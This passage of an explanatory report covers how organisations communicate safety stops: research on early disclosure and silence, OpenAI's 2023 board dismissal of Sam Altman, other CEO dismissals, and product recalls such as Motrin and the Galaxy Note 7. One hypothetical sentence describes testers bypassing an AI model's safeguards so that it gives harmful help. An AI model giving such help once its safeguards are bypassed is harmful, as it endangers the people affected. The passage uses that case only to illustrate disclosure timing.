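The researchers pooled six such experiments with 1,573 students and found that each added explanation made the speaker seem more trustworthy and credible, but no more expert. The effects were modest, and not every experiment showed them on its own. Giving both explanations worked no better than giving one. The researchers also expect the tactic to fail if the true story is unflattering, for example if the speaker found the fault by luck or confessed because an employee threatened to expose him.

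These findings are consistent with each other if one distinguishes being specific from being complete. A statement is specific if it is clear exactly what it covers, and complete if it covers everything. For example, a manufacturer can say on the first day that four batteries from one factory caught fire while charging, without knowing why. That statement is specific but very incomplete.

### Where the benefit shrinks

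Audiences discount a disclosure that looks like a tactic. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that the advantage of speaking first disappeared when participants knew the message was meant to persuade them. This is a good reason to keep promotional language out of a safety announcement. Clementson and Page (2024), in *How spokespeople help or hurt business*, support the same advice. They showed 828 people video clips of a company spokesperson answering questions about a scandal, and plain information did at least as well as storytelling.

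Kim and Lee (2021), in *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication*, collected comments from 286 Korean participants, some of whom saw early disclosure as just another selfish corporate manoeuvre. In an experiment with 426 more, early disclosure still improved judgments of the company's ethics. But it improved the company's credibility and led people to speak well of the company only when the company also took good follow-up action.

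Culture and past conduct matter too. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real cases from Western and non-Western countries and concluded that the tactic may not work the same way or as strongly everywhere. *How to tell the crisis* (2025) studied companies that reported their own legal violations. Disclosure affected people's attitudes by changing how severe they thought the crisis was and how angry it made them, and the effect depended on the company's record of social responsibility.

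Speaking first may matter most with staff. Marquette Today (2022) reports research suggesting that employees who hear about a crisis first from their employer tend to see the employer as more transparent and trustworthy, and may defend it to others. If staff learn of a suspension from the news, their employer loses that advantage with the people who have to carry out the suspension.

Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers, who read about a fictional organisation or an invented crisis and had nothing to lose. The experiments also measured reputation, trust or willingness to buy, which are different from legitimacy. *Crises and Crisis Management* (Bundy, Pfarrer and colleagues, 2016), a review that Coombs co-wrote, lists reputation, trust and legitimacy as separate outcomes. A recall can lower customers' opinion of a firm and still win their acceptance, but it would count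 as a failure in an experiment that measured only reputation.

### Deliberate silence

Alriyami's review lists legal liability, too little time to assess the situation, and difficulty agreeing on one message as reasons organisations keep quiet. Coombs reports in *State of Crisis Communication* that organisations that communicate actively suffer sharper initial falls in share price and reputation than those that say little, but recover faster and more strongly. A manager who watches only the first few days could therefore easily conclude that silence works.

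*When silence is golden* (Le, Teo and colleagues, 2019) argues that silence can sometimes work. It examines eight crises between 2012 and 2017 in which an organisation or leader deliberately said little or nothing. Four were avoiding certain people or questions, or hiding information. Outside pressure eventually forced all four to speak, and their images suffered. In Vietnam, for example, officials withheld details of toxic waste from victims and doctors for months after a steelworks polluted the coast. The other four were delaying until they had investigated. They spoke when they had planned to, and mostly kept or recovered their standing.

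Eight cases from English-language news reports are weak evidence for a rule, and the comparison is biased towards delay. An organisation can stay silent as long as it planned only if outside pressure stays manageable, so those that delayed may have faced easier crises. Even so, in two of the four cases of delay, the silence made the crisis worse, either while it lasted or once people learned of it. The public criticised a Singapore hospital for waiting four months to announce the suspected cause of a hepatitis C outbreak that infected 25 patients. In another of the four cases, Aung San Suu Kyi, then Myanmar's de facto leader, did not address the public for more than three weeks in 2017 while hundreds of thousands of Rohingya fled the country. She kept her support within Myanmar, but that does not make her silence right.

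Apple's case is the most like a safety intervention. After hackers broke into its website for app developers in July 2013, Apple took the site down and posted a maintenance notice. Three days later it told developers about the breach and what it was doing to fix it. Some criticised the delay, and others praised Apple for acting quickly. The short silence did little damage, but the notice didn't give developers the real reason, so they might reasonably be more suspicious of the next maintenance notice.

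Pang, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking the Sound of Silence*, followed this up with an experiment on a nationally representative American sample, comparing a fictitious company that ended its silence as planned with one that outsiders forced to speak. How the silence ended affected how risky people thought the crisis was for society, which in turn affected whether they intended to share information about it. Pang told SMU City Perspectives, in *To speak or not to speak*, that forced disclosure harms an organisation's reputation and relationships. But because the experiment compared two ways of ending a silence, it can't show whether either company should have kept quiet at all.

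Later work has not settled this. For *When silence as a crisis response is golden*, Zhuwakinyu (2025) interviewed 12 South African public relations consultants. The interviews are evidence of what practitioners believe about silence, not of how the public reacts to it.

### When the chief executive should speak

*Crisis leadership*, a comparison of more than 30 crises, recommends that the chief executive speak at the beginning of a crisis if the organisation itself did wrong. Otherwise, it recommends that the chief executive step in when earlier statements need revising, when people question the organisation's integrity, or when the damage to its reputation becomes unbearable. It advises against stepping forward at the height of a crisis.

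That advice is hard to follow, since the damage often seems unbearable at the height of a crisis, and some of the cases offered little information. Saving the chief executive for corrections is easier to defend. If a technical director's first account turns out to be wrong, the chief executive can correct it with more authority, whereas nobody in the company outranks a chief executive who gets it wrong. But when the chief executive personally ordered the stop, people will want to hear the reasons from the chief executive.

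### What to say at once, and what can wait

Whoever orders a stop knows from the beginning why they ordered it, even if they don't know what caused the hazard, how far it extends or who was at fault. "We are still investigating" is therefore a good answer when people ask about the cause, but a poor one when they ask why the stop was ordered.

Suppose a developer withdraws an AI model after testers get past its safeguards. The developer may need weeks to learn why the safeguards failed, but on the first day it can say that testers bypassed them, roughly what kind of harmful help the model gave, and why it chose withdrawal over a quick repair. That explanation of the decision will still be true if the danger later turns out to be smaller, whereas a guess about the cause could turn out to be false.

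In 2016, after recalling phones that overheated, Samsung assured customers that the devices were now safe. Replacement phones then caught fire, and the company had to launch a second recall. Le and colleagues cite an analyst who thought a less conclusive first statement would have given Samsung more time. Coombs similarly warns that denial makes the damage worse if the organisation later turns out to be even slightly responsible.

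Being early matters more than being complete, provided that the early statement is specific about what the speaker knows. It should say what has stopped, who decided, what people must do to stay safe, what prompted the decision and what remains unknown. The cause, the division of blame and the full evidence can wait, and so can an apology if responsibility is unclear. There is good evidence that speaking first works better than letting someone else break the news, and fairly good evidence that detail works better than vagueness. These experiments didn't compare a partial account today with a full one next week, so the preference for speaking today is an inference.

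Organisations that need to speak before they have all the facts usually issue a holding statement, a short first announcement of what is known, what is not, and when more will follow. Coombs suggests preparing fill-in-the-blank templates in advance. Le and colleagues think an organisation may not need a holding statement if it can finish investigating quickly, but that applies when the public has not noticed the problem, which is rarely the case when a service has just disappeared.

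The value of promising an update is less certain. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, passes on advice that organisations gain time and goodwill by explaining why information is missing and when people can expect more. This advice comes from practitioners' experience, and the experiments on early disclosure did not test such a promise by itself. It is plausible, because a stated time gives journalists and customers a reason to wait before settling on someone else's explanation. It also lets them check whether the organisation follows through, and Kim and Lee's result suggests that much of the benefit depends on what the organisation does next. If it misses the deadline, it has to explain a broken promise as well as the original action. It is therefore safer to promise an update by Thursday than an answer by Thursday, and to publish the update even if the only news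 is that the tests are still running.

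## What happened when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive without saying why?

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. The board had full legal power to dismiss him, and it gave one short reason. A law firm's review and a trial have since revealed much of what the directors withheld, so we can now compare what they told people at the time with what they knew.

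### The board's power and its one reason

In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit business that employed nearly all of OpenAI's staff. MacLellan (2023) explained in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* that no investor had a seat on the board, not even Microsoft, which had put in about $13 billion. The board's six members included Altman and Greg Brockman, who was its chairman and the company's president. The other four voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

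In *OpenAI announces leadership transition*, OpenAI (2023) said that a "deliberative review process" had led the board to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The company said this had hindered the board in its duties and that the board had lost confidence in him.

The directors said Altman had been less than candid with them but did not say what about, so their stated reason had almost no content. Readers could easily infer why candor mattered, since a board cannot supervise a chief executive whose word it doubts. But the directors did not explain why they dismissed him that day instead of warning him or arranging a handover. They restated the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, but made no allegation about safety.

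### From Friday to Wednesday

At noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Brockman says he learned shortly afterwards that he had lost his own board seat (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had known since the night before that she would become interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had no warning (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). OpenAI declined to tell reporters what the alleged lack of candour concerned. Microsoft responded calmly in public at first, saying it was committed to Murati and her team. By evening Brockman and three senior researchers, including the director of research, had quit (SiliconANGLE,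 2023, *AI coup*).

On Saturday 18 November, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, but resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever testified under oath in 2025 that he opposed the idea and that the talks soon ended over practical obstacles (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, reproduced on LessWrong).

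On Sunday 19 November, negotiations over Altman's return failed. The board replaced Murati, who had been working to bring him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Around midnight, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

On Monday 20 November, staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them, unless the board resigned. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed when it appeared that morning, and more than 700 had signed by the end of the day. A later summary of trial evidence, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, puts the final figure above 750. The signatories complained that the company's leaders had repeatedly asked for specific facts but had never received written evidence. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said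 publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Shear said that day that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, that it did not concern a specific disagreement about safety, and that he would hire an independent investigator. Even after taking the job, he could not get a full account from the directors, and Bloomberg reported that he had told associates he would leave unless they explained themselves in writing.

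**Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November.** Late on Tuesday evening OpenAI announced an agreement in principle to bring Altman back under a new board of D'Angelo, former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. As concessions to the old directors, Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without their board seats, and the new board commissioned an investigation.

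### What people guessed

Many observers thought that only something dramatic could have led the board to fire the head of such a successful company. MacLellan described a leading theory that Altman was selling products faster than the company could make them safe. On 22 November Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board by letter about a breakthrough called Q\*. In 2025 Toner told The Cognitive Revolution (*Helen Toner*) that the board never received such a letter and that the story was "totally false". She had not corrected it earlier because doing so would have meant discussing confidential research, so the rumour circulated for more than a year without a denial from her.

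Within days, someone who knew the board's thinking gave journalists a more accurate account. According to Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking*, no single incident had led to the dismissal. The majority had come to doubt that Altman was being fully candid, and felt they could not oversee the development of ever more capable AI if they couldn't trust him. This account matched the official announcement, but it came from an unnamed source, and more gripping explanations were also circulating.

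Lightcap's memo probably did the directors more harm than the rumours did. The board's phrase "not consistently candid" was harsh for a corporate departure and led people to expect a scandal. Once a senior executive had ruled out every kind of scandal staff could think of, the removal looked to them like a personal quarrel. The memo was accurate by the directors' own account of their motives, but it presented the breakdown as a failure of communication on both sides, whereas the directors thought the chief executive had misled them.

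### What the directors said later

Toner gave her first long account in May 2024, on The TED AI Show. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright. In October 2023 two executives told the directors about a toxic atmosphere and "psychological abuse", and sent them screenshots. After several weeks of discussion, the directors concluded that they could not believe what Altman told them.

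Later testimony identified the executives. At the directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most of its screenshots came from Murati. In recorded evidence played at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (*In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, Khaleej Times, 2026). McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

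Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed very significantly with Toner's recollection, and he testified in 2026 that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a post that checks Toner's claims one by one, finds several of them true but less damning than they sound. The table lists her main examples with the replies.

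| Toner's example | Reply from Altman or OpenAI | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The board learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter | It was a low-key research release, and the underlying model had been available for about eight months | Altman seems to accept the fact; nobody has published a rule requiring him to tell the board |
| Altman did not disclose that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | The company put the fund in his name temporarily, for speed, and he had no financial interest in it | OpenAI moved the fund out of his name in 2024 |
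| He gave inaccurate information about safety processes | He disputes her account in general | Sutskever's memo alleged a lie about the safety review of one model, but he testified that he knew of it only second-hand |
| He lied to directors to get Toner off the board | He apologised in 2024 for handling the matter without enough "grace and care", but has not admitted lying | The *New York Times* reported that he told others McCauley wanted Toner out, which she called false; Sutskever had at one point supported Toner's removal |

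The third row comes closest to a safety issue. According to Fortune (2023), Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety. But she also says safety was one of the things the board could not trust Altman about. On her account, no particular danger prompted the dismissal, which was meant to protect the board's ability to supervise a dangerous technology. The directors could have given this coherent reason in two sentences on the first day.

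### What the investigation found

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that their announcement accurately described their decision and their reasons, and that they had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without notice to important stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns.

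This gave both sides some support. According to the Daily Journal, Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith. He and his colleagues still expressed full confidence in Altman. "Did not mandate" is also weaker than it may sound, since a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not require dismissal.

The new board had three months and a law firm to investigate, but the summary did not reveal what had destroyed the directors' trust or whether they had good grounds for losing it. Toner and McCauley complained in *The Economist* that OpenAI had kept the full report from staff, the press and the public. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* replies that companies rarely publish internal investigations, and notes the irony of this complaint from directors who had explained so little themselves. Both points are fair.

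Sutskever's deposition is the most useful evidence for Altman's side. OpenAI's lawyer asked him how he knew what was in the memo. One allegation was that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never checked it. (Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has denied that it fired Altman.) Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people the memo named as witnesses because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He also testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until a majority of directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, which helps explain why Brockman and Altman felt ambushed.

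The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

### Why the directors kept quiet

The best-supported explanation for the directors' secrecy is that they feared Altman would outmanoeuvre them. Toner said that if Altman had any inkling of their plans, he would do everything in his power to undermine the board, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear", and he sent it by a form of disappearing email.

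This reasonably explains the secrecy before noon on Friday, but not the silence afterward. Once Altman knew, the directors could no longer surprise him, and their silence gave him and Brockman more time to make their case. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of the two men phoning staff about "an evil coup". *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*, a commentary on Toner's interview, argues that the board had talked for weeks without a leak and could have used that time to draft clear statements and ask the complaining executives to go on the record. That seems right, since drafting would have involved only the directors and the lawyers who already knew.

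The directors also had people to protect. Toner said the executives had not previously felt comfortable sharing their experiences, and that others were frightened of retaliation. In 2025 she said she was still leaving out details partly because she did not want to drag other people in. This is a serious worry in a small leadership team, where a screenshot of a private message identifies whoever received it. According to the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, the directors felt unable to tell the executives demanding evidence that much of it had come from Murati, who was sitting among them. But the directors knew firsthand that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told them about the fund. They could have published both examples without exposing anyone.

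The legal reasons for the board's silence are more mixed. The TED programme's host said Toner had been advised to say little during the investigation, but WilmerHale's work began on 8 December, so that advice cannot explain the silence during the five days in November. Toner has since cited her continuing duty of confidentiality as a former director, and the risk that lawyers would compare her statements for small discrepancies. She has to respect that duty, but a sitting board can decide what its own organisation discloses. The greater legal risk in November was probably defamation. Publicly accusing Altman of lying would have been safe only if the board could prove it, and much of the memo was second-hand. Toner did complain of legal pressure that week, calling one approach from the company's side an "intimidation tactic", but its purpose was to get Altman reinstated, not to silence her.

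Sutskever's testimony suggests a simpler cause, that the directors saw little need to explain because they expected little resistance from staff. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". Axios' source said the directors foresaw a campaign from outside but not near-unanimous opposition from staff, and WilmerHale found that they had not expected to destabilise the company. If they had planned to publish examples, they would have had to check them, and might have found the gaps that OpenAI's lawyer found two years later.

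### Would reasons have changed the outcome?

This view rests on what people asked for at the time. Staff complained in their letter that they had received no facts. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from directors and wondered about "jealousies". Microsoft was publicly supporting Murati on Friday afternoon, so for at least a few hours the board's most powerful partner had not turned against it.

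But the two people who knew the reasons best, Murati and Sutskever, both signed the letter. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought less likely to be devoted to safety, according to a court report carried by SarkariForms. By Monday employees had to choose between Altman and the company's collapse, so someone could think the board's reasons good and still choose Altman. The letter is therefore poor evidence of how many staff thought he deserved to keep his job.

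Toner's specific claims did not force Altman out when they came out in 2024, either. His position was secure by then, so this is weak evidence of what effect they might have had on the afternoon the board removed him. Taylor and Summers also kept him, with all of WilmerHale's evidence available to them, though they were deciding whether to disrupt the company a second time.

Other explanations for the board's defeat have real force:

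- **Money.** Employees were about to sell shares in a deal valuing the company at almost $90 billion, as *Artificial* (2024), a *Wall Street Journal* podcast, recounts. This gave them a strong reason to want the crisis over. It fits badly with the three researchers who resigned on the first night, when leaving could only put their own money at risk.
- **Loyalty and fear.** The same podcast describes Altman as an inspiring leader whose staff believed they were building one of the most important products in the history of technology. Toner adds that some were too afraid of him to speak against him. Nobody can tell from a public letter how many signed for which reason.
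- **Microsoft.** Nadella wanted "to hang on to the band", and his offer turned a threat to resign into a practical plan. Without it, 700 people would have had to find new employers.
- **The successor.** The board had promised a "seamless transition" under Murati, who had supplied evidence against Altman but did not support the board in public. OpenAI had three chief executives in three days.

Microsoft's offer probably mattered most, because it meant employees had nothing to lose by leaving. But it came two and a half days after the announcement, when the board had already lost most of its potential defenders. Money, loyalty and Microsoft explain why so many people wanted Altman back, but not why almost nobody inside the company publicly defended the board. Employees who were inclined to trust the directors had no explanation they could repeat to doubtful colleagues.

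So a fuller explanation on Friday might have divided the staff and given Murati something to defend. It would probably have given the board more time. Whether it would have kept Altman out is much less certain, because he had strong backing and some of the evidence was weak. The workplace experiments on explanations can't settle this, because none of their participants could leave for a richer employer with all their colleagues.

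### Two dismissals with a reason

On 1 September 2025 the food company Nestlé immediately dismissed its chief executive, Laurent Freixe. It announced that he had breached its code of conduct through an undisclosed romantic relationship with a direct subordinate. The chairman and the lead independent director had overseen the investigation, with help from outside lawyers, and the company named Philipp Navratil as his successor the same day. Nestlé explained in a few lines what it had found, which rule he had broken and how it had investigated, and knowing the rule made the dismissal easy to understand.

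No staff revolt followed. The explanation did let people ask more specific questions, such as why an earlier internal inquiry had found nothing, and the chairman, Paul Bulcke, brought forward his own departure to 1 October. Nestlé had a much easier task than OpenAI, though. Anybody can understand a ban on secret relationships with subordinates, but it is harder to explain a judgment, built from many small incidents, that the board can no longer believe its chief executive. Freixe had also held the post for only a year, and no rival was offering jobs to Nestlé's whole workforce.

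McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, on 3 November 2019, saying that he had broken company policy and shown poor judgment in a consensual relationship with an employee. It appointed a successor at once, and investors and staff largely accepted the decision. In July 2020 the company received a tip about other relationships he had had with employees. It sued him, alleging that he had concealed them, and in December 2021 he returned cash and shares worth more than $105 million.

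In January 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Easterbrook with misleading investors about the circumstances of his dismissal. He agreed to a $400,000 penalty and a five-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a listed company, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also faulted McDonald's for not telling shareholders that it had used its discretion in treating the dismissal as "without cause", which let him keep shares and options he would otherwise have lost. It did not fine the company, citing its cooperation.

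McDonald's therefore gave a reason that was true as far as the board knew, and people accepted it. But the reason explained only the chief executive's dismissal, not the terms of his departure, which shareholders were also paying for. OpenAI's directors were arguably more open about what troubled them than McDonald's was about the money, yet they fared far worse. Whether people accepted a reason depended less on how complete it was than on whether they could understand it and had any cause to resist.

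### What listed companies must disclose

A company with publicly traded shares in the United States must report a chief executive's departure on Form 8-K within four business days. It must give the date but need not give the reason. Anything it says must not mislead investors, including by omission, and its annual statement to shareholders must explain executives' pay and severance. McDonald's did not meet this last requirement. In Switzerland, where Nestlé has its main listing, a company must promptly announce facts likely to move its share price significantly.

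These listing rules did not apply to OpenAI, because it had no publicly traded shares. The general law against fraud still covered private sales of its shares, including the sale employees were waiting for.

If OpenAI had been a listed company, American rules would not have required the board to say why it dismissed Altman as chief executive. But the directors also removed him from the board, and a listed company that removes a director for cause must briefly describe the circumstances. It must also show the director its filing and publish any letter he writes in response. Under that rule, the board would have had to say more than it did, and Altman's reply would have appeared alongside its account within days.

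## What do product recalls show about hidden, late and vague reasons?

Recalls are the safety interventions that ordinary people know best. Firms explain them in a fairly standard form, which makes their reasons easier to compare than a board's reasons for dismissing a chief executive. A recall also works only if people believe it. A company can stop selling a treadmill overnight, but it can't collect the ones already in people's homes, so each owner has to read the notice, decide that it applies and act on it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees most household goods, announces about 400 recalls a year. In *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye* (2017), Kaye called consumers' response to many of them "frustratingly and dangerously low".

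### What a recall notice must contain

When the CPSC orders a recall, its rules specify what the notice must contain. The firm must use the word "recall", describe the product, and give the number of units and the dates of sale. It must describe the hazard so that consumers can readily identify the reasons for the recall. It must also report any deaths and injuries, with the victims' ages, and tell owners what remedy they can have and how to get it. Firms agree to almost all recalls voluntarily and negotiate the wording with the agency, which uses much the same list.

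The CPSC's notice *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016) is typical. It told owners that the phone's battery could overheat and catch fire, that the recall covered about 1.9 million phones, that Samsung had 96 reports of overheating in the US, and that they should switch the phone off and take a refund or an exchange. It did not explain why the batteries failed or give the date when Samsung first heard of the fires, and that date is often what angry customers most want to know. Carmakers have to disclose more. They must give the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a chronology of the events that led them to conclude that a defect existed, and the agency publishes it.

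### The Motrin buyers

By November 2008 McNeil, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, knew that some packs of its painkiller Motrin did not dissolve properly. It told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) but not the public. In spring 2009 it sent contractors into convenience stores to buy up the tablets while posing as regular customers. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Sues Johnson & Johnson Over "Phantom Recall" of Defective Motrin* (2011) quotes their instructions: "THERE MUST BE NO MENTION OF THIS BEING A RECALL".

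Internal emails leave little doubt that the motive was to avoid publicity. Several appear in *Johnson & Johnson's Recall of Children's Tylenol and Other Children's Medicines* (2011), the record of a hearing by the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. One manager called avoiding a formal recall "a major win for us, as it limits the press". Another email advised staff to tell customers who asked that the company no longer made the eight-tablet vial, which was true but concealed the recall.

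Secretly buying the tablets could clear the shelves but could not help anyone who already had a vial at home. An executive estimated that the company got back about 1 per cent of what it had shipped. In Oregon alone, 787 vials remained unaccounted for. In July 2009, one of the secret buyers in Oregon became uneasy and reported the scheme to the state's pharmacy board, which told the FDA. McNeil then held an ordinary recall, in early August according to the FDA, though Oregon's lawyers date the official announcement to February 2010.

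The two sides dispute how much the FDA knew. The same manager wrote that McNeil had negotiated an agreement with the agency for a "soft market withdrawal". In *Statement of Joshua M. Sharfstein, M.D*, Sharfstein (2010), the FDA's principal deputy commissioner, testified that McNeil's report to the agency in April 2009 did not fully disclose the scale or method of the withdrawal. He conceded that the FDA should have demanded a recall sooner, but noted that it had no legal power to order one for a drug. Johnson & Johnson's chief executive, William Weldon, acknowledged that the buyers had made more than 200 store visits before the company mentioned any purchases to the FDA.

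Weldon insisted that the tablets were only slow to relieve pain and endangered nobody. If he was right, an open recall would probably have drawn little attention, and the company made the story bigger by hiding it. Oregon's appeals court also faulted the concealment. According to the Daily Herald's *Court revives Oregon suit over 'phantom recall' of Motrin*, the chief judge described the wrong as failing to tell buyers about a known risk, whether or not anyone proved that a bad tablet was sold in the state. Johnson & Johnson settled the case in 2017 for $406,100 plus interest and costs (Mealey's, 2017).

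### Doubts about the Tylenol story

Johnson & Johnson is also the textbook example of openness. In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules containing cyanide, and the company recalled 31 million bottles worth over $100 million at retail. At the 2010 hearing one congressman contrasted the company's handling of Motrin with its response in 1982.

According to *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982), published two months after the deaths, executives first heard that nobody used cyanide on McNeil's premises, then learned that a laboratory next to the factory did use it, and told the press the next morning. James Burke, the chairman, wanted a national recall by the following Monday. The FBI advised against it because the poisoner might feel he was winning, and the FDA feared that it would cause more anxiety than it relieved. The FDA agreed only on the Tuesday,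 after an apparent copycat poisoning in California. Burke and his colleagues were Moore's main sources, so this is largely the company's account of itself. Still, officials urged caution while the company pressed to go further, which is the reverse of what happened with Motrin.

The company also gave a reason that outsiders could test. The poisoned capsules came from two factories, in Pennsylvania and Texas, but people had died only around Chicago, so the company concluded that somebody had tampered with the bottles after they left the factories. People are still testing it. Waxman's *Netflix's Tylenol Murders Doc Dives Into a Chilling Unsolved Crime* reports on a documentary series whose makers raise the possibility of contamination during production. They point to the cyanide at the company's facilities and to a woman in New York state who died after taking Tylenol in 1986, when the bottles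 already had safety seals. Johnson & Johnson, which played a leading part in the original investigation, has repeatedly denied that its plants were the source, and the crime remains unsolved.

Even if the company's version is right, the case is a poor guide for firms that are at fault. The company's survey found that 87 per cent of Tylenol users understood that the maker was not responsible, which made candour much easier. Yet 61 per cent said they were unlikely to buy the capsules again. The openness may have won acceptance for the recall and kept the blame away, but it did not make people less afraid of the capsules.

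### "An abundance of caution"

On 2 September 2016, two weeks after launching the Galaxy Note 7, Samsung stopped selling it and offered to replace every one it had sold. It was acting "out of an abundance of caution", according to Android Authority's *Consumer Reports is not happy* (2016), and assured customers that very few phones posed a risk, but it did not tell them to stop using the phone.

The phrase "out of an abundance of caution" comes from the legal Latin *ex abundanti cautela*, which describes a step that is probably unnecessary. Given as the reason for a recall, it implies that the product is probably fine, which discourages owners from returning it. It also makes the firm look generous without disclosing what the firm found. Samsung had a good finding to announce, since it had counted 35 faulty phones worldwide.

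A week later CPSC (2016) told all owners to power the phones down, and aviation officials told passengers not to switch them on or charge them in flight. The formal American recall came on 15 September. By then Samsung had received 92 US reports of overheating, and one family's Jeep had burned (Bailey and Anderson, 2016). Kaye said that anyone who thought a company could manage such a recall alone "needs to have more than their phone checked". A Gartner analyst said Samsung's statements had left many customers confused. Consumer Reports (2016) noted criticism of Samsung for not informing the regulator when the first fires came to light in late August.

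Replacement phones then caught fire too, and in October Samsung withdrew the model. The October notice listed 96 reports of overheating, 23 of them new since September, although the September total had been 92. The number of burn reports fell from 26 to 13. Investigators had presumably thrown out some false or mistaken claims, but the notice gave no explanation, so anyone who compared the two notices could reasonably wonder which to believe. A firm that lowers its count of injuries should explain why in the same announcement.

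Samsung (2017) presented the cause of the Galaxy Note 7 fires on 23 January 2017, alongside executives from three outside testing organisations that had done their own investigations. The original and replacement batteries came from different suppliers and had different faults, which is why the first remedy failed. This was Samsung's first explanation of the cause, and it came more than three months after the company scrapped the phone, which cost it $5.3 billion in operating profit, according to Fortune's *Samsung Explains Why Its Galaxy Note 7 Smartphones Kept Bursting Into Flames* (2017).

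Owners had returned 97 per cent of the Note7 phones sold in the United States by mid-January, before Samsung explained the battery failures. A former CPSC director called that rate "almost unheard of" in Consumerist's *Samsung Investigation Reveals New Details About Note7 Battery Failures* (2017). So people will act on a clear hazard without knowing its cause, as the research on early statements would suggest. But owners were also offered a full refund and extra incentives, they could not take the phone aboard an aircraft, and in December Samsung sent out software that stopped the remaining phones from charging. The return rate is therefore weak evidence that people accepted the company's explanation.

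Caution can be an honest reason when nobody has been hurt and the firm can't tell which units are bad. The recall of children's medicines in April 2010 covered more than 135 million bottles. Weldon described it as precautionary, and the FDA's review of over 2,400 reports found no direct link between those products and any serious harm. But the FDA had also found a factory that did not properly investigate complaints, and a parent who heard only that the recall was precautionary would not have learned this.

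An earlier recall of children's Tylenol shows how a firm can be specific with one audience and vague with another. Representative Dennis Kucinich told the 2010 hearing that McNeil's letter to health professionals in September 2009 named a bacterium, *B. cepacia*, and warned of the danger to children with cystic fibrosis or weak immune systems. He said the company's notice to the public six days later mentioned neither the bacterium nor the danger. Johnson & Johnson maintained that it had never found the bacterium in any product it sold. But parents can buy this medicine without seeing a doctor, so those with the most vulnerable children could have missed the warning.

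### Peloton and the rule that slows the regulator down

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act can delay the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in warning the public about a named product. Before the CPSC publishes information that identifies a manufacturer, it must normally give the firm 15 days to comment and take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and fair. If the firm objects, the agency must give further notice, and the firm can go to court to block publication. Reports that firms file about defects have stronger protection from disclosure. The CPSC can move faster if it formally finds that public health and safety require it. The rule protects firms from mistaken accusations, which can ruin a small company, but it also gives a firm time to bargain while people go on using the product.

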